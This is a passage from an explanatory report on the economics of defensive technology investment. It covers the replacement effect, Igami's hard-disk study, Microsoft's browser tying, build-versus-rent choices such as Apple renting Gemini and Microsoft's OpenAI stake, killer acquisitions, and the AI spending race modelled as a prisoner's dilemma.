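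The incumbent's lead also depends on the higher bidder being certain to win. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982) models research spending as only improving a firm's chance of success. Gilbert explains that if the innovation would make the old technology worthless, the incumbent then invests less than the challenger, because it keeps earning its old profit until one of them succeeds.

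A simplified version of the argument, with no race against time, uses the figures from Arrow's case. Let $q$ be the probability that an entrant succeeds if the incumbent does nothing, and suppose that the incumbent's own project would certainly succeed first. The incumbent's baseline is $100(1-q)$, so

$$\text{Incumbent's gain} = 110 - 100(1-q) = 10 + 100q$$

The incumbent's gain is 10 if entry is impossible, as Arrow found, and 110 if entry is certain, the same as the entrant's. At a 30% chance of entry the gain is 40, so an incumbent that would have to pay 50 should still not spend.

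The same calculation with Gilbert and Newbery's figures gives the incumbent a gain of $60q$, since it loses 60 only if the entrant succeeds. The incumbent will outbid an entrant willing to pay 40 only if $q$ is above two thirds.

Uncertainty doesn't always favour the entrant. Gilbert reports that if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to find plausible cases where the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, argues that the replacement effect disappears when anyone can enter the race and the incumbent can commit to its research budget first. Extra research by the incumbent then drives out some of the outsiders' research, so it doesn't end the incumbent's existing profit any sooner.

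### What happened to the makers of hard disks

The hard disk industry, one of Christensen's main examples, offers a way to measure these effects. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the period from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers switched from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Makers of the larger drives had reason to launch the smaller ones early, before other firms filled the market. But each small drive they sold might replace a large one they would have sold anyway. Igami calls this replacement effect cannibalisation.

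The working version, Igami (2013), *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, sets out the method in detail. Across the changes in drive size in the data, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did adopted it about two years after the entrants. For the switch to 3.5-inch drives, Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other. He used this to calculate what each firm would have earned with any given number of competitors. He then estimated the adoption costs that best explained when firms adopted the new drives, entered the market or left it.

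With this model, he could simulate the industry's history again with one motive removed at a time. He removed cannibalisation by splitting each incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and one free to launch new ones. He removed preemption by having firms ignore their own effect on how many competitors they would face.

| Simulation | Entrants' lead in adoption (percentage points) |
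|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Same adoption cost for both | 51.7 |

The lead is the share of entrants that had adopted the new drives by a given year minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period. Cannibalisation accounts for about half of it in these simulations, and for at least 57% in the published version. Preemption was also a strong motive, since the lead would have been 59% wider without it.

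Igami estimated that adoption cost incumbents 1.99 and entrants 4.60, so higher costs do not explain why incumbents were slower. When he set both costs at 3.30, most incumbents never adopted. The entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up in the industry, much of which a firm could recover by selling the business, so entrants may still have been better at the innovation itself. Igami could not calculate standard errors for these costs in the working version, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

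A pessimistic forecast of what would happen without spending would eventually have been right for these firms. By 1998, no company in the data made only the old drives. But the decline took more than a decade, and adopting the new drives did not guarantee survival. The number of incumbents making both sizes fell from a peak of seven to four by 1998. A manager in 1981 who credited the new drives with saving the whole business would have overstated the case for them.

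Incumbents could also wait too long to spend. In Igami's model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new drives rose to 37% a year just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1%. About a dozen firms were already making the drives by then, and one more could not expect to earn back its costs. The incumbents that had missed their chance were therefore right not to spend, even though their prospects without the new drives were terrible.

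Igami's model can't show how often managers misjudge a baseline, because it assumes they correctly foresaw demand and production costs. He also chose an industry, hard disks, in which the new product replaced the old one. Evidence for using hard disks as a precedent for AI assistants or glasses would also need to cover new products that did not replace old ones.

### How a complement can become a rival platform

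A threat may come from a company that makes the incumbent's product more useful. In the 1990s, Microsoft had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers, according to a court ruling reproduced by PBS. Windows attracted customers because it had the most applications, and its large customer base led developers to write more of them. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to a competing system, OS/2 Warp, and gave up in 1996.

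People installed Netscape's web browser, Navigator, on their Windows computers because it made the computers more useful, so Netscape did not have to persuade anyone to give up Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice, which sued Microsoft in 1998, argued that this made browsers a threat to Microsoft. Once a browser was on enough computers, developers could write applications for it instead of for Windows. Those applications would run on any operating system that had the browser, so customers would have less reason to stay with Microsoft.

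Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, built a theory of how an incumbent might respond. Carlton and Waldman (2005), in *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, explain its two-period version. A rival can make only the complement in the first period but can also enter the main market in the second. The incumbent can keep the rival's complement out by tying, which means selling its own complement and its main product only as a package.

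Suppose a rival must spend 30 to enter the complement market and 40 to enter the main one. It expects to earn 20 from the complement in each of two periods and 45 from the main product in the second. That total of 85 exceeds its costs of 70, so it enters both markets. If the incumbent uses tying to shut it out of the first period, the rival can expect only 65, so it enters neither market and the incumbent keeps its monopoly. If competition would have cut the incumbent's second-period profit from 100 to 50, the incumbent could afford to lose almost 50 on the tie, ignoring discounting.

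Carlton and Waldman show that tying can also work when the complement becomes more valuable as more people use it. This case is closer to the government's argument about Netscape. The incumbent can sometimes get the same result through prices alone, by charging almost nothing for its complement and more for its main product.

Microsoft gave away its browser, Internet Explorer, despite spending more than $100 million a year on development and another $30 million on marketing, according to ITPro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*. Microsoft also withheld technical information from Netscape for three months, so Netscape missed the launch of Windows 95 and that year's holiday season. Zuckerberg later feared similar treatment from Apple and Google.

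Microsoft's browser could protect the company's profits without making money or even winning the browser market. As the US Department of Justice argued, Microsoft only had to prevent any single rival from gaining enough users to become a platform. Suppose Microsoft stood to lose $5 billion of profit a year. Spending $130 million a year would then break even if it reduced the chance of that loss by 2.6 percentage points, but few people can estimate a probability that precisely. The calculation also leaves out the legal cost. US courts later held that Microsoft had broken antitrust law in defending its monopoly.

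It is hard to tell from the antitrust case how bad Microsoft's baseline was, because both sides had reason to exaggerate the threat from Netscape's browser. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, took the threat seriously, and in a passage the Justice Department quoted he called Netscape a new competitor "born" on the internet. In Microsoft's reply to the trial judge's findings in 1999, he said that "no company has a guaranteed position" in the industry. But by then he was defending the company against a charge of monopoly and had good reason to describe its position as fragile. The government also had reason to exaggerate, because Microsoft could hardly have harmed competition by crushing a browser that was never going to compete with Windows. The department even claimed that weakening the browser threat had "by itself" preserved the monopoly.

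The judge was more cautious. He thought it unclear whether developers would ever write a full range of applications that didn't rely on Windows, and he expected such software to take several years to open the market to a competitor. If he was right, Microsoft's profit in the late 1990s was fairly safe even without Internet Explorer, and the spending protected later, less certain profit. People did later run full applications in browsers, and Microsoft still sells Windows. This is only weak evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts, because Microsoft controlled the leading browser when the threat was greatest.

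### Writing the baseline

A board can check a forecast of what happens without the spending if the forecast includes the threat, the date, the profit at risk and the evidence that would show the threat isn't coming. For example, suppose a hotel-booking company earns 100 a year, 40 of it from customers who use one maker's phones. Its managers want to spend 6 a year for five years on their own AI assistant. They warn that the phone maker's assistant will take over the company's business on those phones.

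If that means losing 40 a year from the start, the loss over five years is 200. Ignoring discounting, an assistant costing 30 that prevented three quarters of that loss would save 150, so few boards would reject it.

The managers should state the threat as a specific action by a specific company. "The phone maker will let its assistant book hotels without opening our app" is clear enough to forecast, while "AI will disrupt travel" is too vague. The managers think there is a 50% chance that the phone maker will do this. They should also check whether it would go ahead if their company stayed out, because some of a rival's spending may be a response to the company's own.

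The date matters because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong. People can keep predicting that AI will ruin Google Search, for instance, however many years pass without it happening. The booking company's managers look at how the phone maker has introduced other features and decide that it could not offer hotel bookings before the third year. The booking company's profit is therefore safe for the first two of the five years.

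If the threat arrives, the managers expect the company to keep about half of the 40 a year it earns on those phones, because some customers collect loyalty points or want to compare many hotels. The company could recover another 4 a year by cutting its advertising on the phones. That leaves a loss of 16 a year, or 8 a year after allowing for the 50% chance that the threat arrives. The baseline is therefore 100 a year for the first two years and 92 a year for the next three.

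The expected loss over five years is now 24 instead of 200. The company's own assistant would prevent 18 of that loss at a cost of 30, leaving the company 12 worse off. From the third year on, the project costs 6 a year and prevents a loss of 6 a year, so even over a longer forecast the company would never recover the 12 it spent before the threat could arrive.

Finally, the managers need evidence that would look different if the threat weren't coming. An announcement by the phone maker is poor evidence, since it might announce a booking feature that few people go on to use. A trial of the feature with some of its customers would tell the company more. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the assistant will handle at least 5% of hotel bookings in the trial by the end of the second year if the threat is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the assistant falls short of 5%, the probability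 that the threat is real drops from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 20\%$$

The expected loss falls to 3.2 a year, and preventing three quarters of it is worth 2.4, well below the project's cost of 6. If the assistant reaches 5%, the probability rises to 80% and the expected loss to 12.8 a year. Preventing three quarters of that is worth 9.6, so the spending is justified from then on. The managers should write down the 5% figure at the start, because people who have spent two years on a project can usually find a reason to treat 3% as alarming too.

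## Choose between owning, renting, backing a partner and giving technology away

The hotel-booking company should not build its own assistant, because it would spend 30 to prevent an expected loss of 18. Renting one might still be worthwhile. Suppose an AI company charged 3 a year for an assistant that would prevent half of the expected loss of 24. The hotel-booking company could start paying in the third year, since the threat can't arrive before then. It would spend 9 to prevent an expected loss of 12.

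Instead of building a technology, a firm can rent it, buy a company that already has it, or take a stake in a supplier. It can also develop the technology and release it for free so that no rival can charge much for it.

| Choice | Cost | Control | Speed | What is left if the bet fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | High, and mostly paid before any return | Full | Often years | Skilled staff and some reusable assets |
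| Buy | The target's value plus a premium | Full, if regulators allow the deal | Months, plus any review | A business to run or resell, often at a loss |
| Rent | A fee, often rising with use | Whatever the contract grants | Months | Nothing owned, but little lost |
| Take a stake | The price of the shares | Often slight without a separate contract | Fast if the supplier has a product | Shares that may be worth little |
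| Give away | The cost of building, plus lost sales | Little over who uses it | As slow as building | Technology for the firm's own use |

### When building beats renting

Building works best for a firm that will use the technology at very large scale. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion a year to develop and $1 a year per user to run, while a supplier charges $3 a year per user for an equivalent model. Building is cheaper above 500 million users, which few firms have. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research on computer vision that found most potential uses of AI were unattractive to firms that had to build the models themselves.

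An owner is also safe from hold-up by a supplier, but takes on the risk that its own technology won't work. In the earlier example, a firm earns 100 a year and would earn 70 without protection. Building, at 20 a year, created 10, and renting, at 8 a year, created 12. Those results hold only if building succeeds and the rent stays at 8.

If building succeeds with probability $p$, it creates $30p - 20$ a year on average, because the firm pays the 20 either way. The supplier, meanwhile, could raise the rent to 20. The firm would pay no more than that, since renting lifts its profit only from 70 to 90. If the supplier does this with probability $h$, renting creates $12(1-h)$, so renting is better when

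$$12(1-h) > 30p - 20$$

If building is certain to succeed, the firm should rent only if the chance of a rent increase is below 17%. If building has a 90% chance of success, that threshold rises to 42%. If the chance of success is below two-thirds, building loses money on average, while a renter can always stop renting. The formula slightly overstates the case for renting because it leaves out what the firm spent on adapting its products to the supplier's technology.

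### Apple rents its AI models from Google

Apple, whose phones many other firms depend on, chose to rent. In January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). The models would help power a new version of Siri, Apple's assistant.

Apple and Google didn't disclose the price of their multiyear AI deal. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) puts Apple's planned payment at about $1 billion a year. Apple has about 1.5 billion iPhone users, according to Fortune (2026), so it would pay roughly 67 cents a year per user. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract and not a licence.

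Apple seems to have far more freedom than an ordinary customer. The Information reported that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models, including some that run on Apple's devices. In June, Apple described a family of five models it had custom-built with Google. Apple also kept the parts of the assistant that customers deal with. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), the new Siri uses Apple's own index of personal content and its own service for questions about current events. Apple could in principle replace the underlying model without customers having to learn a new product.

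Renting a model doesn't provide everything an assistant needs. In November 2026, Apple was still rolling out its new assistant, Siri AI, which The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool* still describes as based on Gemini. The article also reports that Apple now pays several news publishers according to how much of their reporting the assistant uses.

The financial attraction is that low capex leaves more free cash flow. Evans (2026) reports in *Apple Q4 financials* that Apple generated $145.1 billion of cash from operations in the year to September 2026 and had free cash flow of $136 billion. The difference implies capex of about $9 billion, compared with about $211 billion at Amazon over roughly the same period.

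AI costs Apple more than its low capex suggests. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports research and development costs of $34.0 billion for the first nine months of the fiscal year, up from $25.7 billion a year earlier. Apple attributes the increase mainly to staff and to infrastructure, including investments in AI. The increase is more than eight times the reported yearly fee for Gemini. The cost of running Siri AI in the cloud will be included in the services business's cost of sales, according to remarks by Apple's finance chief quoted in Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026). It will therefore reduce Apple's profit margin without adding to capex. Some of the capex that Apple avoids is presumably in Google's accounts, since Apple uses processors in Google's cloud.

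Apple's results also shouldn't be credited to the deal. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year, and Evans puts iPhone sales growth at 21%, but nearly all of those sales came before customers had Siri AI. Yu and colleagues scored large companies on how deeply they had adopted AI, and Apple was the only one of the seven largest American technology firms that didn't get the top score. Its good year is therefore better evidence of how it performs without heavy AI spending. Being behind in AI did it little harm in the short run, which gave it time to wait for a supplier. It might have had less time if people had begun choosing phones for their assistants.

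The main danger is that Apple has strengthened a rival. *Apple s'associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* (Joux, 2026) calls the deal risky because it puts Gemini on iPhones as well as Android phones. Fortune suggests Google may get a share of the revenue when people find and buy products through the new Siri. If assistants become the way people shop, that share could matter much more than $1 billion a year. Apple's custom work with Google also makes switching harder, because Apple would have to repeat much of it with another supplier.

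Apple has alternatives. Fox Business' *Apple posts record June quarter as iPhone sales surge* quotes Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, calling open-source AI models "useful", shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot launched one that rivals some of the best American systems in performance. Google also has reasons to treat Apple well, having paid it an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be its default search engine. An ordinary app developer has nothing comparable to offer Google, so it should not expect the terms Apple gets.

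### Microsoft's stake in OpenAI

In June 2019, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, its chief executive, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's search case against Google. Scott wrote that he had become very worried about Microsoft's gap with Google, and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model, because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. In that time, Google had put BERT into products and started on larger models.

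Nadella forwarded the email to Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted to do the deal. The following month, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

Scott's argument was largely defensive, and it was more specific than Zuckerberg's case for buying Unity because Scott cited a test Microsoft had run and a delay it had measured. This was good evidence that Microsoft was behind, but he didn't estimate how much profit Microsoft would lose by staying behind, which the board would have needed to know to choose between investing $1 billion and $10 billion.

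Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemical paper on the economics of AI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and had rights to use its models and products until 2032. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

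Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models protects its existing business more than its OpenAI shares do, because it lets Microsoft put the technology into its own software. Microsoft could have negotiated similar rights without owning shares, though OpenAI might have charged a higher fee. The shares gave Microsoft little control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Altman returned within days, after Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, so Microsoft's influence came partly from its ability to employ OpenAI's staff and run the models itself.

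Shares can also compensate a firm for a loss it can't prevent. Suppose an AI company's success would reduce a software firm's value by 30 and raise the AI company's value by 200. A 15% stake would then gain 30, leaving the software firm's shareholders no worse off, before counting what the stake cost. But if the AI company were publicly listed, those shareholders could buy its shares themselves. This reason for taking a stake will therefore weaken if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, as Joux reports both want to do.

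### The Anthropic stakes and circular revenue

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in two stages, in 2023 and 2024, and valued its stake at $60.6 billion by February 2026, according to Grogan. Google also owns part of Anthropic. Its stake was 14%, with no voting rights or board seat, according to court documents reported by the New York Times in March 2025. Both investors sell computing power to Anthropic and compete with it with their own AI models.

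Grogan objects that much of the money returns to the investor. A cloud company invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the investor's cloud, and the investor reports that spending as revenue. The AI company's growing need for computing also helps to justify a higher valuation when it next sells shares. Because the investor is also the supplier, it gains from the AI company's spending, whereas an ordinary investor would press the company to economise.

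Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in an AI company, which spends all 10 on the cloud company's computing, and that computing costs 6 to provide. The cloud company reports revenue of 10 and a profit of 4, although no outside customer has paid for anything. It has spent a net 6 in cash and received shares in the AI company. If those shares are worth more than 6, the deal creates value for the cloud company's investors even though the revenue is circular. But if the cloud company had to turn away another customer who would have paid 10 for the same computing, the shares really cost it 10.

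The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who treats the cloud revenue as evidence of demand for AI. An investor can correct for this by subtracting the AI company's purchases from cloud growth, at least up to the amount invested. For Microsoft, that amount is $13 billion, only about 5% of OpenAI's $250 billion commitment. OpenAI has to get the rest from customers and other investors, and Microsoft bears the risk that it can't.

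Grogan also distrusts Amazon's valuation of its stake, which relies on Amazon's own models and assumptions instead of an exchange price. This is a fair reason for caution, but Amazon didn't invent the increase in value. In February 2026, outside investors led a $30 billion round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The price they paid makes the stake's value more credible, although they may have overpaid.

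If Amazon bought its stake in Anthropic to keep customers from moving to a cloud with better AI, investors should judge that defence by how many customers stayed because AWS offered Anthropic's models. The gain on Amazon's Anthropic shares doesn't measure this, because it would have been the same if no customers had stayed for that reason.

### Why a firm might give its technology away

In a 2002 essay, the software developer Joel Spolsky argued that smart companies try to make the complements of their products cheap. Suppose customers will pay up to 100 in total for a phone and the apps they want on it. If the apps cost 40, the phone maker can charge no more than 60. If equally good apps are free, it can charge up to 100. The phone maker would therefore gain from paying for the free apps itself if they cost it less than 40 per customer. Google earns its money from search and advertising,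 so it had a similar reason to give phone makers the Android operating system.

Zuckerberg applied much the same reasoning to AI in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, a set of models that anyone could download and, within limits, modify and use commercially. In an open letter, he wrote that Apple's restrictions on what Meta could build had convinced him not to depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta did not earn its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama would cost it less than a similar release would cost OpenAI. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it an industry standard. He wrote that Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs and letting suppliers standardise on them.

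Meta's licence required a company to ask for permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Meta could therefore give the technology to small developers without automatically giving it to its largest rivals.

The letter conflates the benefit of having a model with the benefit of giving it away. Building Llama protected Meta from relying on a closed supplier, and would have done so equally well if Meta had kept the model to itself. The case for releasing Llama has to rest on the additional effects of release, such as outside improvements and lower prices for AI, which might encourage people to make more posts and ads for Meta's apps.

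Suppose Meta gains improvements worth 2 by releasing a finished model and avoids an expected loss of 6 from a rival controlling the market. If Meta could otherwise earn 5 by selling access, the release is worth 2 + 6 − 5 = 3. But if other companies release equally good models anyway, Meta's release might prevent a loss of only 1, and giving the model away would leave Meta 2 worse off.

Grogan notes that by early 2026 the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions, and names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, so Meta could benefit from cheap AI without paying for all of it. Meta changed its approach with its newer Muse models, selling access through an interface instead of releasing the models. The arithmetic would explain the change, but Meta may have had other reasons. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about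 what it released openly. Llama had also become less likely to be an industry standard after developers received Llama 4 poorly that spring.

Free models haven't stopped rivals from charging for theirs. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion more than a year after DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's, although Grogan believes free models have destroyed the lasting advantage of companies that train large models. Giving technology away holds down a rival's price only if customers regard the free version as a close substitute, and a firm has to keep paying for new versions to make sure they do.

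### Buying a company that might become a threat

A buyer gets technology, staff and customers at once, and may also remove a competitor. Facebook paid about $1 billion for Instagram in 2012, when Instagram had 13 employees and almost no revenue. In an email that February, Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time", because buying young social networks would let Facebook copy their features before anyone else reached their scale. Facebook kept Instagram running and turned it into a large advertising business, so the purchase brought an offensive return as well as a defensive one.

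Some buyers shut the new product down. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma looked for such "killer acquisitions" in a 2021 paper, using data on more than 16,000 drug projects. Most drug projects fail, and a change of owner can disrupt even a good one, so a closure after a purchase doesn't show that the buyer set out to kill the project. The researchers therefore compared buyers that already had a competing drug with buyers that did not. Development was 23.4% less likely to continue when the buyer had a competing drug. The effect was concentrated among buyers that faced little competition or had many years left on their patents, and so had the most profit to protect.

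"Killer Acquisitions", a study of the drug industry, estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to shut down a product that could have competed with the buyer's own. These purchases were disproportionately common just below the size at which companies must notify the US antitrust authorities. The percentages shouldn't be applied directly to technology firms, because competing technology products are harder to identify. Researchers can match drugs by the disease they treat and how they work, but a photo app may become a rival in messaging, shopping or video. The study is still good evidence that some firms buy a new product mainly to protect an old one.

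Antitrust law limits defensive acquisitions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020, alleging that it bought Instagram and the messaging service WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networking among friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its position when it bought the companies. He found that TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta for people's time. When TikTok became unavailable in India, for example, many of its users switched to Meta's apps.

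The ruling protects other buyers less than Meta's win suggests. Meta won largely because a strong competitor had appeared since the purchases, and Boasberg didn't find that a dominant firm may buy its rivals. A firm whose purchase had secured its monopoly would have a weaker defence. Meta also spent five years in litigation that put its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp at risk, and the FTC has appealed.

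A board considering an acquisition should allow for the chance that regulators will stop it. In December 2023, Adobe abandoned its $20 billion purchase of Figma, a rival in design software, after European and British regulators objected. Adobe had spent 15 months pursuing the deal and had to pay Figma a $1 billion termination fee.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Renting is a good starting point for a firm that needs the technology soon, can choose between several suppliers and keeps its own relationship with customers. It becomes dangerous when there is only one good supplier, particularly if that supplier competes for the same customers. The firm can reduce the danger by negotiating for the right to run the technology on its own servers and by keeping its products easy to move to another supplier, as Apple has tried to do. If suppliers are still likely to raise their prices sharply,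 a firm with hundreds of millions of users and a good record in the technology may do better to build its own.

Taking a stake in a supplier as well as signing a supply contract makes most sense when the supplier is young and needs money or computing power badly enough to grant rights it would refuse an ordinary customer. Without those rights, the stake is a financial investment and the firm should judge it as one. Buying the whole company is better if its value depends on close integration with the firm's own products, or if a rival would otherwise buy it. The firm then needs a realistic chance of approval from regulators, and should expect its own emails about removing a competitor to appear in court.

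Few firms should give technology away for defensive reasons. A firm that does so must earn its profit elsewhere, need the technology for its own products and be able to keep the free version close to the best available. It should also check whether anyone else is about to give away something just as good. If so, it can benefit from cheap technology without giving up any sales.

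## Allow for what rivals will do

A firm that builds its own technology will usually earn less from it if its rivals build something similar. Some observers think this has trapped the large AI companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each one spends because the others do, although all would earn more if none did. Buntz (2026) describes their choice roughly this way in *The gunslinger's dilemma*. Whether the claim is right depends mainly on how much each firm earns when all of them spend.

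### The dilemma in numbers

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to spend heavily on AI. The table shows one firm's yearly profit after the cost of any spending. Its rival faces the same figures.

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 10 | 3 |
| Firm spends | 12 | 6 |

If the rival holds back, the firm earns 12 by spending and 10 by holding back. If the rival spends, the firm earns 6 by spending and 3 by holding back. Spending is the better choice either way. The same is true for the rival, so both firms spend and earn 6, though each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

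If the firm doesn't spend, its annual profit will fall from 10 to 3, because the rival will spend either way. The baseline here is therefore 3, and spending adds 3 a year because it leaves profit at 6. A manager who uses 10 as the baseline will refuse to spend and end up with 3.

Suppose a firm can spend 7 to improve its chatbot and earn 10 more, 4 from new uses and 6 from rivals' customers. The firm gains 3 by going ahead. If every firm does the same, none of them wins the 6, and each spends 7 to earn 4. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) offers a reason why AI firms might face figures like these. In its model, part of a competitor's income comes from being good and the rest from being better than everyone else.

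Kuhle also finds that if returns rise steeply enough with quality, firms will invest until they can't borrow any more. He derived this for people investing in their education and extended it to chatbots by analogy, so it is not evidence of what a better chatbot earns. Amazon's Andy Jassy expects much less of a race for first place. According to Millward's *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (2026), Jassy thinks six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. Amazon would benefit from this outcome because it sells access to many companies' models. If Jassy is right, a firm that spends alone might earn 9 instead of 12, and two firms that trusted each other would both hold back.

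### Staying out, or enlarging the market

Now suppose the firms build more than customers will pay for, so that each earns only 2 when both spend, and the other figures stay the same. If its rival is committed to spending, a firm should stay out, because it would earn 3 by staying out and only 2 by spending. The firm would therefore be wrong to argue that it has to spend because its rival is spending.

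The firm should still spend if the rival is likely to hold back. If $q$ is the probability that the rival spends, spending is better when

$$2q + 12(1-q) > 3q + 10(1-q)$$

which is true when $q$ is below two thirds.

If each firm earns 11 when both spend, spending is again the best choice whatever the rival does, but both firms earn more than if neither had spent. This can happen when AI brings in new customers and creates new uses. The firms are then not in a dilemma, and both would lose by agreeing to stop spending.

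Buntz names the outcomes in his version of the game but doesn't assign them numbers. If everyone spends, the result is "costly parity"; if one firm waits alone, it will "fall behind". He argues that falling behind is so unattractive that many leaders treat spending as insurance. But a firm should spend for that reason only if costly parity is better for it than falling behind. That may be true for Microsoft but not for a small cloud company, which could spend everything it has and still not reach parity.

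### What an outsider can observe

Nobody outside the firms can see these payoffs. Outsiders can look for unsold capacity, follow prices and ask who is using the computers.

| Each firm's profit if both spend | Capacity | Prices | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: a crowded market | Much of it unsold | Too low to recover the cost of building | Too few paying customers |
| 6: a dilemma | Mostly in use | Falling faster than costs | Often the firms' own products, to keep up with rivals |
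| 11: a growing market | Sold almost as soon as it is ready | High enough for a good return | Customers with new uses, or products that earn more |

Data centres can be full in either a dilemma or a growing market, so prices and users are better evidence. Falling prices are not necessarily a bad sign, because newer chips also make computing cheaper to supply. If the price of a unit of computing falls from 10 to 7 while its cost falls from 6 to 3, the seller still makes 4 on each unit. If the cost falls only to 5, the seller makes 2.

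A firm's own use of its servers is harder to interpret. A search company might keep its servers busy producing AI answers that stop people from leaving but bring in no extra advertising. Its profit would still be lower than before the race began. If the same servers raised the price of each advertisement, the spending could be part of a growing market.

In the third quarter of 2026, cloud computing looked most like a growing market. Sales rose 39% at AWS and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Sales at Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). The three companies could hardly have grown that fast by taking customers from one another.

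Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, which implies that its operating margin also rose, from about 35% to 39%. A price war would normally have reduced the margin, but it mostly reflects older and smaller investments. Jassy wrote in a statement on Amazon's website that much of AWS's 2026 capex would bring in money only in 2027 and 2028. Much of the cost isn't in the margin yet either, because depreciation on a server starts when the server goes into use.

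Jassy also wrote that Amazon was not spending the money "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to a substantial part of the new capacity. One of them, OpenAI, has promised more than $100 billion. By October, AWS reportedly had $578 billion of unfilled orders. These orders are better evidence of demand than a forecast, although Amazon, like Microsoft, bears the risk that OpenAI can't pay.

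Rivals' spending can also raise a firm's costs. When every large firm wants the same components at once, prices rise and some of the return goes to the component makers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast by $20 billion in July because memory had become more expensive. If that explains the whole increase, the extra money bought no extra computing power.

A company can face a growing market in one business and a dilemma in another. While Google's cloud sales were doubling, growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Google may need AI in search just to keep people who would otherwise ask a chatbot. The slowdown doesn't prove this, since search might have slowed for other reasons. But Google's cloud growth isn't evidence that its spending on search is paying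 off.

### Why executives would rather spend too much

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst from Barclays asked whether the industry might have too much capacity by 2025. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He argued that Alphabet could use any excess equipment in its other businesses, because the equipment was widely useful and would last a long time. He thought it would do more damage to fail to invest at the forefront of a technology that affected search, YouTube and cloud computing.

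More than two years later, the glut had not arrived. In October 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply," as Chittum reports. Jassy said customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed capacity, according to D'Innocenzio. Any cloud company that cut back in 2024 to avoid a glut would probably have had to turn customers away. These remarks support Pichai's judgement. But low enough prices can always create more demand than a company can meet, so an investor also needs to know whether those prices will cover the cost of the next data centre.

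Jassy described AI as a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that AWS would have revenue of $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. AWS's revenue is now running at $184 billion a year, so reaching $1 trillion would require growth of about 40% a year for five years, or 18% a year for ten. He is describing a growing market, in which Amazon should spend even if no rival threatens it.

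In an interview reported by Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that wasting that much would be "very unfortunate", but thought that "the risk is higher on the other side", that of building too slowly. For example, if a company builds for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive in five years and it arrives in three, the company is out of position for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

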